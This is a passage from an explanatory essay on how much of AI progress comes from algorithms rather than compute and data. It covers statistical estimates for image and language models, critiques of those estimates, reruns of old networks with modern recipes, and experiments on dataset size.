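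Data also accounts for a larger share in the later pairs. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were trained on the contest's images, whereas Google trained BiT-L and the vision transformers on far larger collections. Extra data also helps more when compute is plentiful. At AlexNet's values, a small increase in C improves accuracy about twice as much as an equal increase in D. For a 2018 network with 70 times AlexNet's compute and the same images, C is 2.5, and a small increase in C helps only a little over half as much as an equal increase in D.

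Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally. But their compute variable counts operations, which grew because of larger budgets as well as faster chips, so the 44% they assign to compute in the step from AlexNet to ViT-H/14 does not measure the contribution of faster chips alone.

A share near one half is not unusual elsewhere in computing, and in some fields researchers can test it directly by running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who got old machines and programs running again for SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Programs from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Koch and colleagues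 found that computers became about 20 times faster over two decades, while algorithms became 9 times faster for linear programming and 50 times faster for linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### The same method applied to language models

Ho and colleagues used a similar equation to study 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text, on three standard test collections. They started from a scaling law in which the loss depends on N, the number of parameters (adjustable weights), and W, the amount of training text. Then they let both become more effective with time. With t for the years since a reference date, the fitted equation is

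L = (A / N^0.068) × e^(−0.004t) + (B / W^0.040) × e^(−0.036t),

where A and B differ between the test collections.

The doubling time calculation is the same as for images. The effective number of parameters doubles in 0.068 × ln 2 / 0.004 years, or about 12 years, and the effective amount of text in 0.040 × ln 2 / 0.036 years, or about 9 months. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × W, so the two growth rates add, and effective compute doubles in a little under 9 months. Resampling gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

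This is nearly the same rate as for images, but here progress seems to act like extra data instead of extra compute. That difference is unreliable because neither of the two coefficients on year is statistically significant on its own, and they move in opposite directions across the resamples. Only their combined effect on compute is stable.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The ten best versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6. As a simpler check that didn't use an equation, they compared how much compute successive models had used to match three well-known ones. The halving time was 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM.

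The Transformer, the largest single innovation they examined, improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" extends its trend over 2014 to 2023 and estimates that better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied 58% of that growth.

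The estimate of 22,000 is much less certain than the halving time. It uses the 7.8-month halving time from the ten best equations, whereas a halving time of 8.4 months would give about 7,400 over nine years. No comparison between models in the sample shows a gain as large as 10,000. The extrapolation also assumes that each saving is equally large at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total at 3,360 and attributes 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to scale-dependent improvements.

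Measured by Shapley values, algorithms again account for a shrinking share of the gain. Better algorithms account for 41% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to an improved recurrent network from 2016. They account for 19% of the gain from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 5% of the gain from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2. Ho and colleagues summarize these results as 60 to 95% of the gain coming from scaling and 5 to 40% from algorithms.

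Compute's share seems far larger in these figures than in those for images, but part of the difference comes from the definitions. For language models, "scaling" includes larger datasets, because training on more text takes more compute. If we add the compute and data shares together for AlexNet to ViT-H/14, scaling accounts for 56%, compared with 81% for the step from the 2012 network to GPT-3.

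### How much the fitted equations can support

Erdil and Besiroglu describe their sample as inadequate in size and quality. Quite different sets of coefficients fit it about equally well, and without further constraints the coefficients for data took unrealistic values in about 5% of the resamples. They therefore added priors that pull each coefficient toward zero unless the results support a different value.

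They chose the strength of this pull by testing how well the equation predicted networks it had not seen. The prior on the year, compute and data coefficients has a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09). That is about twice the fitted values for year and compute, so the pull on those two is gentle. The priors therefore did not dictate the result, but they were necessary because the networks alone were not enough to determine the shares, especially the share for data. The intervals for the coefficients come from only 100 resamples, so each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three of them.

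A larger problem is that the year term captures every improvement over time that the equation does not measure separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the procedure to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more labor or capital and attribute to productivity. The equation similarly attributes to algorithms whatever progress it does not assign to compute and data, so underestimating the contribution of compute would inflate the share assigned to algorithms.

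This matters because compute and the year rose together. In the extreme case where compute quadruples each year and all networks from the same year use the same amount, the results would show only that C rises by 0.37 a year in total. A compute coefficient of 0.12 would then imply that algorithms double effective compute every 5 months, while a coefficient of 0.20 would imply a doubling every 17 months. Both coefficients would fit equally well, and both are inside the published interval of 0.075 to 0.229.

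Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation makes it hard to separate the two in language models. They tested some of the other assumptions. Allowing for differences in vocabulary size changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.0 months. When they let the rate of progress change once between 2016 and 2020, they found a pronounced difference only if they put the change at the start of 2017. They had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

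The residual also includes unmeasured improvements in data. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish the effect of cleaner text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data matters far more than most recent algorithmic changes.

For images, whether the share assigned to algorithms includes gains from better data depends on which networks one compares. AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same photographs, so the 65% for algorithms includes no gain from better photographs, though it may include gains from better ways of cropping and altering them. For BiT-L and the vision transformers, the equation accounts for the number of additional images but not their quality or variety, so some of the gain assigned to algorithms may be due to data.

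### The choices of individual laboratories

The equations can separate the effect of compute from that of the year because networks from the same year used different amounts of compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to how the equations use these differences. Ho and colleagues assume that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given time, but some laboratories are ahead of others, and a laboratory decides how large a training run to pay for after seeing how well its algorithms work in small experiments.

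If the laboratories with the best algorithms also do the largest runs, their models are better for both reasons, but the equation includes only the size of the run and so attributes the whole advantage to scale. It then overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If instead a laboratory with superior algorithms can stay ahead with a modest run while its rivals spend heavily to keep up, large runs look less useful than they are, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high.

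Whitfill shows this formally for the amount of training data, in a simplified version of the equation:

ln L = constant − β × ln W − b × t − β × q.

Here b is the effect of a year and q is a laboratory's unobserved lead over the others. The rate of algorithmic progress is b / β. Leaving out q biases β upward if q and the amount of data rise together, and downward if one rises as the other falls. Either way, b / β is biased in the opposite direction from β.

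The effect can be large. Whitfill ran simulations with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's lead and its data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how far apart one assumes the laboratories to be.

Whitfill does not know whether the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high or too low, since both are plausible, but cites one piece of evidence that it is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. If β is closer to 0.37 and their estimate of b is right, Ho and colleagues overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine, and the halving time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

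Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there is another explanation for the gap. Ho and colleagues had already noticed in their original paper that their exponents were small. They pointed out that about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. Over much of this range, two published scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes, so it is hard to distinguish them using this sample.

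A ninefold error is also hard to reconcile with direct measurements. If the halving time were six years, the compute needed for a given translation quality would have fallen by less than a third in the three years between Seq2Seq and the Transformer. Hernandez and Brown found that it fell 61-fold. Seq2Seq was an ensemble, but even a generous allowance for that doesn't explain the difference.

For images, Hernandez and Brown's retrained networks are a better check, because the size of the original runs did not affect the compute they measured. If selection explained the whole gap between their figure of 16 months and the equation's figure of just under 8 months for a similar accuracy, the equation would overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about two. An error of that size is quite possible, and correcting it would noticeably reduce algorithms' share in the table.

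Whitfill recommends experiments that vary compute and algorithms separately. Failing that, researchers could look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing the quality of their algorithms.

### How far apart the estimates are

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) partly avoided the problem that compute and time are correlated. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then measured the effect of compute only within families of models that shared the same algorithms and data, so the models in a family differed mainly in the size of their training runs. They had enough results for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each.

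On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

This approach addresses part of Whitfill's objection, since differences between laboratories cannot distort a slope measured within one model family. But the result depends heavily on which family is used. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a factor of 4 a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives a factor of 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The central estimate rises to 9 if one follows the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones. All these figures assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale.

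Anson Ho, the first author of both language-model papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Across the estimates, the error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. Updated data had also widened the 95% interval for that paper's estimate to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

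Some methods produce absurd results when they have data on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho discards such cases, and his best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This covers all stages of training, including those after the initial training on text, and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

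| Estimate | Subject | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Recent language models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Recent language models | 10× | 2–50× |

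The higher figures do not prove that progress sped up, because the later estimates use different tests and include more of the training process. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, rejects the claim of exponential gains in training efficiency. As a quick check, it uses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 and costs 600 times less to train. Over about seven years, that reduction works out to a factor of 2.5 a year, partly due to cheaper hardware.

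The disagreement had not narrowed by late 2026. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines four efficiency estimates, including the 9 months for images and the 8.4 months for language, and notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude.

The shares vary less than the rates because they depend on the logarithms of the rates. Using the 2025 estimate for language models, Tadepalli calculates that algorithms and data supplied 52% of the growth in capability. The 2024 rate gives 40% if physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year. At that same growth in compute, Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year gives a share of 32% to 72% of the growth in effective compute, with physical compute supplying the rest.

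## Older image networks rerun with modern methods and machines

Whitfill's solution to the weaknesses of the statistical estimates was to vary compute and algorithms separately. This is possible with image networks because many old ones are now cheap to train. A researcher can train an old network with newer methods while keeping its design and data, or keep the old methods and use far more compute.

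### A 1989 digit network on a 2022 laptop

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights, and it learned from 7,291 grayscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the trained network misread 5.0% of the 2,007 test digits.

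Andrej Karpathy considers this the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation, and he reran it in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022). The same 23 passes through the images took about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air's processor, about 3,000 times faster than the original. Doubling the speed every two years, as in Moore's law, would have made it about 90,000 times faster. The old method adjusts the weights after each image, which probably leaves much of a modern chip idle, and an A100 GPU was slower than the laptop. Karpathy expects that processing all the images at once on a GPU would make training another 100 times faster.

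The copy isn't exact. The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a larger public collection, to the same size. The 1989 paper also leaves out how some units connect. Karpathy used plain gradient descent, whereas LeCun and colleagues used a variant of Newton's method. The rerun made 82 mistakes on the test digits, compared with 102 in 1989, and Karpathy used the 82 mistakes as the baseline for all later improvements.

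Karpathy then added modern techniques one after another.

| Change, on top of those above it | Passes | Test error | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun of the 1989 method) | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
| AdamW optimizer | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Shifted images | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |

The 1989 network used squared error as its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Cross-entropy is now standard for choosing among categories. Switching to it removed every mistake on the training digits but added five on the test digits, which is overfitting. AdamW adapts the size of the adjustment for each weight separately. Shifting the images by up to one pixel in each direction helped most, with 29 fewer mistakes. Rectified linear units alone had done little for the original network, so dropout probably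 caused most of the improvement in the last step. With so few test digits, a difference of five or ten mistakes may be chance, but the total drop from 82 to 32, about 60%, is too large to be chance.

The improved network needs no more compute to read a digit than the old one, but training it takes almost four times as long. Karpathy estimates that this would be nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun and colleagues could have run the training for that long, so lack of compute would not have prevented them from building a much better digit reader, at least once someone knew how.

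More data helped too. With 50,000 training digits, the 1989 method made 54 mistakes and the modern one 24. New methods removed 50 mistakes with the small dataset and 30 with the large one, an average of 40. New data removed 28 with the old methods and 8 with the new, an average of 18. By these averages, which are Shapley values, methods account for 69% of the improvement and data for 31%. But both the new methods and the larger dataset used extra compute. The 1989 method made 100 passes through the larger dataset, processing 30 times as many images as the original run, which would have taken the workstation about three months.

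Karpathy also built a miniature vision transformer with roughly as many weights and operations as the 1989 network, but could not get it to match the convolutional design. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a stroke in one corner resembles a stroke in another. A transformer has less of this knowledge built in, and this one had only 7,291 digits to learn it from. One informal attempt is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that some improvements depend on scale. Someone who had invented the vision transformer in 1989 would have had good reason to drop it. Karpathy thinks residual connections and batch normalization also matter only in much larger networks.

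After exhausting the easy ideas, Karpathy concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. The 1989 run needed about 64,000 multiplications and additions per image, roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP in total, and the workstation performed about 250,000 FLOP per second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 60,000 years. Even with the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured, it would have taken more than 1,300 years.

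### Old backpropagation on new chips

The opposite experiment took place shortly before AlexNet. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) describes using "good old" backpropagation to train plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The main novelties were the size of the networks and the use of GPUs to train them. The training data also included distorted copies of the digits, but that technique was already established. The error on MNIST was 0.35%. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports that the best result by anyone else had stood at 0.4% for seven years. A committee of several such networks then reached 0.31%.

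According to the 2010 paper, training big MLPs on ordinary processors was "next to impossible". Its result directly supports the compute-bottleneck thesis because an old algorithm beat more elaborate methods as soon as the hardware allowed. However, the margin was small: the error rate fell from 0.4% to 0.35%, which removed an eighth of the remaining errors on a task that researchers had nearly solved. The result also provides little evidence about performance on photographs.

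### Recipe and design in ResNets

The most useful reruns on photographs use ResNet-50 and other ResNets. Three groups retrained these networks with a modern recipe, meaning the whole training procedure: the loss, the optimizer, the number of passes over the training images and the ways of distorting them.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the ResNet-50 design and changed only the training recipe. The original network had reached a top-1 accuracy of 75.3%, and the PyTorch version reached 76.1%. The paper's three recipes all blend pairs of training images, train the network to identify both objects, and use an optimizer suited to large batches. They differ mainly in training length.

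| Recipe | Passes | Image width (pixels) | GPU-hours (V100) | Operations, PyTorch recipe = 1 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 90 | 224 | not given | 1 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 60 | 0.6 | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 220 | 3.3 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 440 | 6.7 | 80.4% |

The relative operation counts follow from the number of passes and the image size. Recipe A3 shows clear algorithmic progress, gaining two points with about 40% less compute. Recipe A1 gains another 2.3 points but uses nearly 12 times as much compute as A3. The total gain of 4.3 points therefore came from more compute as well as better algorithms, without changing the network's design.

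In *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), Bello, Fedus and colleagues raised the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-200, from 79.0% to 82.2% with new training methods, and then to 83.4% with two small design changes. They attribute three quarters of the total gain to the training methods, but these again included more compute, because training went from 90 passes over the data to 350.

They added the changes one at a time, and some of them lowered accuracy. The extra passes alone lowered it by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and they became useful only together with techniques against overfitting. Dropout lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The next step, reducing weight decay (a steady pull of all weights toward zero), raised it by 1.5 points, but the effect of this step depended on the other techniques in use. In a ResNet-50 without other protection against overfitting, reducing weight decay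 lowered accuracy by a full point, while with dropout and two other techniques it raised accuracy by half a point. A list of gains in one particular order therefore credits each technique with gains that are partly due to the others, as in the invented example of compute and algorithms.

The interactions are not always so strong. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) tested many techniques separately and then together, on small versions of the photographs. The sum of the separate gains was only slightly larger than the combined gain.

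In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) went furthest in rebuilding the design. They first trained ResNet-50 for 300 passes with a recipe borrowed from vision transformers, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Keeping that recipe and the convolutions, they then replaced other parts one by one with their counterparts in the Swin Transformer, a leading vision transformer of the time. Widening the layers and using filters that need less compute, each working on one channel of the image data, added a point. Removing most of the nonlinear units and enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 pixels each added 0.7 points. The finished network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for the Swin Transformer, using about as much compute per image.

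By this count, the recipe added 2.7 points and the design 3.2, so training methods account for 46% of the gain, compared with the three quarters that Bello and colleagues found. The split depends heavily on how much the old network's training is improved first. With the same number of passes over the training data, recipe A2 had already brought an unchanged ResNet-50 to 79.8%. The new design adds only 2.2 points to that result, although ConvNeXt might also have gained from a better recipe.

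Liu and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied each of their changes separately in convolutional networks over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them. A larger ConvNeXt from the same paper, trained first on 14 million images, reached 85.8% accuracy with 25.5 billion operations per image. A much wider ResNet, trained first on the same images, had needed 840 billion to reach 85.4%. The ConvNeXt therefore took about 33 times less computation to run, though the saving in training may be different.

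### When the recipe decides the winner

Published comparisons often make gains from a better training recipe look like gains from a better design. ResNet-50-D, a slightly altered 2018 version of ResNet-50, had a published accuracy of 79.3%, 3.2 points above PyTorch's ResNet-50, but its inventors had also improved the training. When Wightman and colleagues trained both networks with recipe A1, ResNet-50-D reached 80.7% and ResNet-50 reached 80.4%. The advantage of ResNeXt-50, a 2016 relative with its filters split into groups, shrank from 1.5 points to 0.1.

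This matters for statistical estimates such as Erdil and Besiroglu's, which rely on published accuracies. Their calendar-year term combines improvements in design and training. But the published accuracy of an old network is what its designers achieved at the time, which may be well below what the design could reach.

Using one recipe for every network can also make a comparison unfair, because the recipe may suit one network better than another. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, with the same number of passes through the data. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 reached 79.9% accuracy and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the recipe tuned for DeiT-S, DeiT-S reached 80.4% and ResNet-50 79.2%. Recipe A1 improved ResNet-152 by 3.7 points but lowered the accuracy of the newer EfficientNet-B4 by 1.3 points, because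 that network already had a good recipe.

Random variation between runs is a smaller problem. Over 100 runs of recipe A2 that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Chance therefore can't explain differences of several points, but it could explain ResNeXt-50's advantage of 0.1 points.

### Convolutional networks with a transformer's budget

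All these ResNets are small by the standards of the 2020s, and the usual argument for vision transformers is about their performance at large scale. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced them, found that they needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same average performance across five datasets.

Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that the ResNets in such comparisons were weak baselines. They trained NFNets, purely convolutional networks from 2021, on about four billion labeled images and then fine-tuned them (briefly trained them further) on ImageNet. They measured compute in core-hours on TPU-v4, a Google chip for neural networks, and estimated how long published vision transformers would take on the same chip.

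| Network | Type | TPU-v4 core-hours | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The best NFNet without extra images had reached 86.8%. The convolutional network improved steadily with more compute, following a scaling law like those for language models, and did about as well as transformers trained with similar compute. The comparison is only approximate because the transformers learned from a somewhat smaller collection of three billion images, and Smith and colleagues had optimized their network for the TPU-v4. Training it on the older TPU-v3 would take about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, evidently a slip), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.

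Networks that combine convolution with the transformer's attention mechanism may still be better than either alone. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes one that almost equals an earlier NFNet with half the training time. The choice among good modern designs therefore seems to change the compute needed by a factor of between one and four, and compute budgets differ by far more than that.

Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients, the values used to adjust each weight. Much earlier research went into meeting that condition, including rectified linear units, batch normalization and residual connections, which all help keep the training of deep networks stable. NFNets also date from 2021, so their success doesn't show that a design from 2012 would have performed as well.

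### A design with no knowledge of images

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tried a much older design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats an image as a plain list of numbers. It would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. Without extra data, their best MLP reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, even after 5,000 passes through the training data, while a ResNet-18 reached 93.2% and 69.7%.

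The best MLP pretrained on 12 million images from the full ImageNet collection reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the ResNet-18 trained without extra data. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories it reached only 43.3%, or 51.5% when its predictions were averaged over 100 random crops per image. Error kept falling as a power law as compute grew, with exponents from 0.12 to 0.35 depending on the experiment. Halving the error takes seven times the compute at the highest exponent and more than 300 times at the lowest.

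Bachmann and colleagues read this as evidence that scale can make up for a lack of built-in knowledge. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet shows how much scale is needed. Their largest MLP has 124 million weights, and training it for 800 passes through 12 million images took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, some 15 times what AlexNet used. It was also trained on nine times as many images as AlexNet, yet it did worse than PyTorch's copy of AlexNet, which gets 56.5%. Part of the shortfall comes from shrinking the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels to save compute, and Bachmann and colleagues never meant to compete with the largest models. They ran all their experiments on one GPU, on which this training run took about 100 hours.

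The MLP also used newer methods, namely residual connections, a normalization technique and an optimizer from 2023. It needed the random crops, flips and blended images too. Without them, an MLP trained first on the 12 million images reached only 69.9% on CIFAR-10, less than one trained with them on just the small dataset. From flipped and cropped images, the network learns that a mirrored or shifted cat is still a cat, which is some of the knowledge its design lacks.

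### AlexNet itself

None of these studies tuned a modern recipe for AlexNet, although many measurements of progress start from it. The commonly used copy comes from PyTorch, whose documentation describes a "simplified training recipe" that closely reproduces the original results. Hernandez and Brown used its top-5 accuracy of 79.1% as their target. According to LibreYOLO's *LibreAlexNetb cls*, a 2026 release of the same weights, this version lacks local response normalization and is not the two-GPU network of 2012. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses the same PyTorch collection. In that collection, batch normalization raises the accuracy of VGG-19, a deep network without residual connections, from 72.4% to 74.2%.

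In a newer rerun, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports training AlexNet, VGG-16, several ResNets and two vision transformers for 300 passes each on H100 GPUs. The rerun had a different purpose, which was to test whether a certain way of presenting images makes networks rely more on shape. All the networks got the same training recipe, and DeiT-S and ResNet-50 show that a shared recipe doesn't reveal how good each network could be.

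It is hard to guess from AlexNet's successors how much a modern training recipe would help it. Recipe A1 improved ResNet-18 by only 1.7 points, less than half of ResNet-152's gain, and the shorter A3 made ResNet-18 worse. Modern recipes work largely by preventing overfitting, which is less of a problem for small networks. AlexNet has five times as many weights as ResNet-18 and overfitted badly in 2012, so it might gain more than ResNet-18 did.

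### Software, error floors and hindsight

A rerun can show that a result was possible with a particular design, dataset and amount of compute. It is less reliable for assigning credit for progress, because some modern knowledge gets into the old network unnoticed. For example, PyTorch's default settings reflect decades of experience with starting weights and numerical precision. Karpathy had to guess how LeCun and colleagues chose their starting weights, and his copy of their network made a fifth fewer mistakes than the original before he deliberately improved anything. The copy may have done better because it used different digits, or because his guesses were better than the original choices.

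Errors that no method can remove can also distort the shares credited to compute, data and algorithms, because they make whichever improvement comes last look small. In a companion paper on zip-code digits, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues warned that both their training and test sets contained many examples that were ambiguous, unclassifiable or wrongly labeled. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but carry only one label. On a corrected set of labels, recipe A1, which uses nearly 12 times more compute than A3, leads it by 1.2 points instead of 2.3.

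Hindsight is the most serious problem. A rerun partly measures how little effort went into the old baseline. There is much less left to improve when competitors have already tuned a network hard. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes AI agents that reworked the recipe of one of Jordan's CIFAR-10 programs and cut the time to reach 96% accuracy by under 5%, from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. Some of that gain came from skipping progress checks during training.

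Modern researchers also know which ideas to try. The four improved versions of the 1989 network required 186 passes in all, which would have taken about 24 days on the old workstation, not counting failed experiments. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes. Wightman and colleagues used 22,000 GPU-hours on just the 100 runs that measured the effect of chance. Dropout and shifted images don't need a fast computer, and researchers in 1989 might have found them with more effort. But they had fewer chances to find such techniques because trials took days, and less reason to look for them because their networks were too small to overfit as badly as AlexNet did.

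## Experiments on the number of training images

After 2012, neural networks kept improving in the ImageNet contest without a larger dataset. The winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). These results don't show how much a larger dataset would have helped, or whether AlexNet would have won with a smaller one. Researchers have studied such questions by varying the number of training images while keeping the network fixed.

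### Extra images for AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network on the full ImageNet collection, then fine-tuned it on the contest's images. Its top-5 error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network trained only on the contest's images. With nearly twelve times as many images, the error was 1.6 points lower, a 9% reduction in errors, though some of that gain may be due to an extra layer in the pretrained network. A single AlexNet had already improved on the 2011 winner by 7.6 points with no new images.

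Creating altered versions of the existing training images also helped. Randomly changing their color and brightness lowered top-1 error by more than a percentage point. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used random crops and mirror images, but gave no figure for their effect.

### Three hundred million photographs

Five years later, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet-101 on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% were wrong. After fine-tuning on the contest's images, the network reached a top-1 accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained only on those images. Training first on a collection 250 times as large thus reduced errors by about 8%.

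Sun and colleagues also tested object detection, in which a program must locate objects as well as name them. The score on a standard test rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. When they trained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images, the score grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. The variety of categories mattered little, since 30 million images gave a score of 31.2 with 941 categories and 31.9 with all 18,291.

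Larger networks gained more from the extra images. The detection score rose by 1.87 points for ResNet-50 and 3 points for ResNet-152. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes the same pattern in experiments with Instagram photographs, where accuracy also grew logarithmically and network size limited the gain.

Sun and colleagues believe they underestimated the value of data. They based their training settings on experience with a million images, and they stopped after four of about ten planned passes because those four had taken two months on 50 GPUs. But their curve also includes the effect of extra compute. They made four passes over each subset of images, so the network trained on 300 million images used 30 times as much compute as the one trained on 10 million.

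### How many images it takes to halve the error

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the Chinese company Baidu, measured the effect of adding more images of the same kind. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, they trained ResNets on parts of the contest's dataset, from one image per category to 800, and searched for the best network size each time. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, error followed a power law,

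E = a × m^(−β),

where m is the number of images. The exponent β was 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error.

To halve the top-1 error, the number of images must grow by a factor k such that

k^(−0.309) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.309) ≈ 9.4.

Halving the top-1 error takes 9.4 times as many images. Starting from 1.28 million images, the first halving therefore takes 12 million and the second 114 million. Halving the top-5 error takes only 4.1 times as many images. The best number of weights also grew with the number of images m, as m^0.573, so a network trained on 9.4 times the images needs 3.6 times the weights. If the operations per image grow in proportion to the weights and the number of passes over the images stays the same, halving the top-1 error takes about 34 times the compute.

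The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many images AlexNet needed to win. Its top-5 error would have risen from 18.2% to the runner-up's 26.2% if the dataset had been smaller by a factor of (26.2/18.2)^(1/0.488), or about 2.1. So with 600,000 images, a single AlexNet might only have tied with the runner-up. The exponent comes from a different network, and the older method would also have lost some accuracy with fewer images, so the true number may be lower. Still, this is good evidence that the breakthrough required a large dataset. According to Understanding AI, the earlier Caltech 101 dataset had only 9,000 images in 101 categories.

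Hestness and colleagues also found that better designs and optimizers lowered the whole error curve but hardly changed its slope. If so, a given improvement has the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed factor at every scale. A method that cuts top-1 error by 10% has the same effect as using 0.9^(−1/0.309), or 1.4, times as many images.

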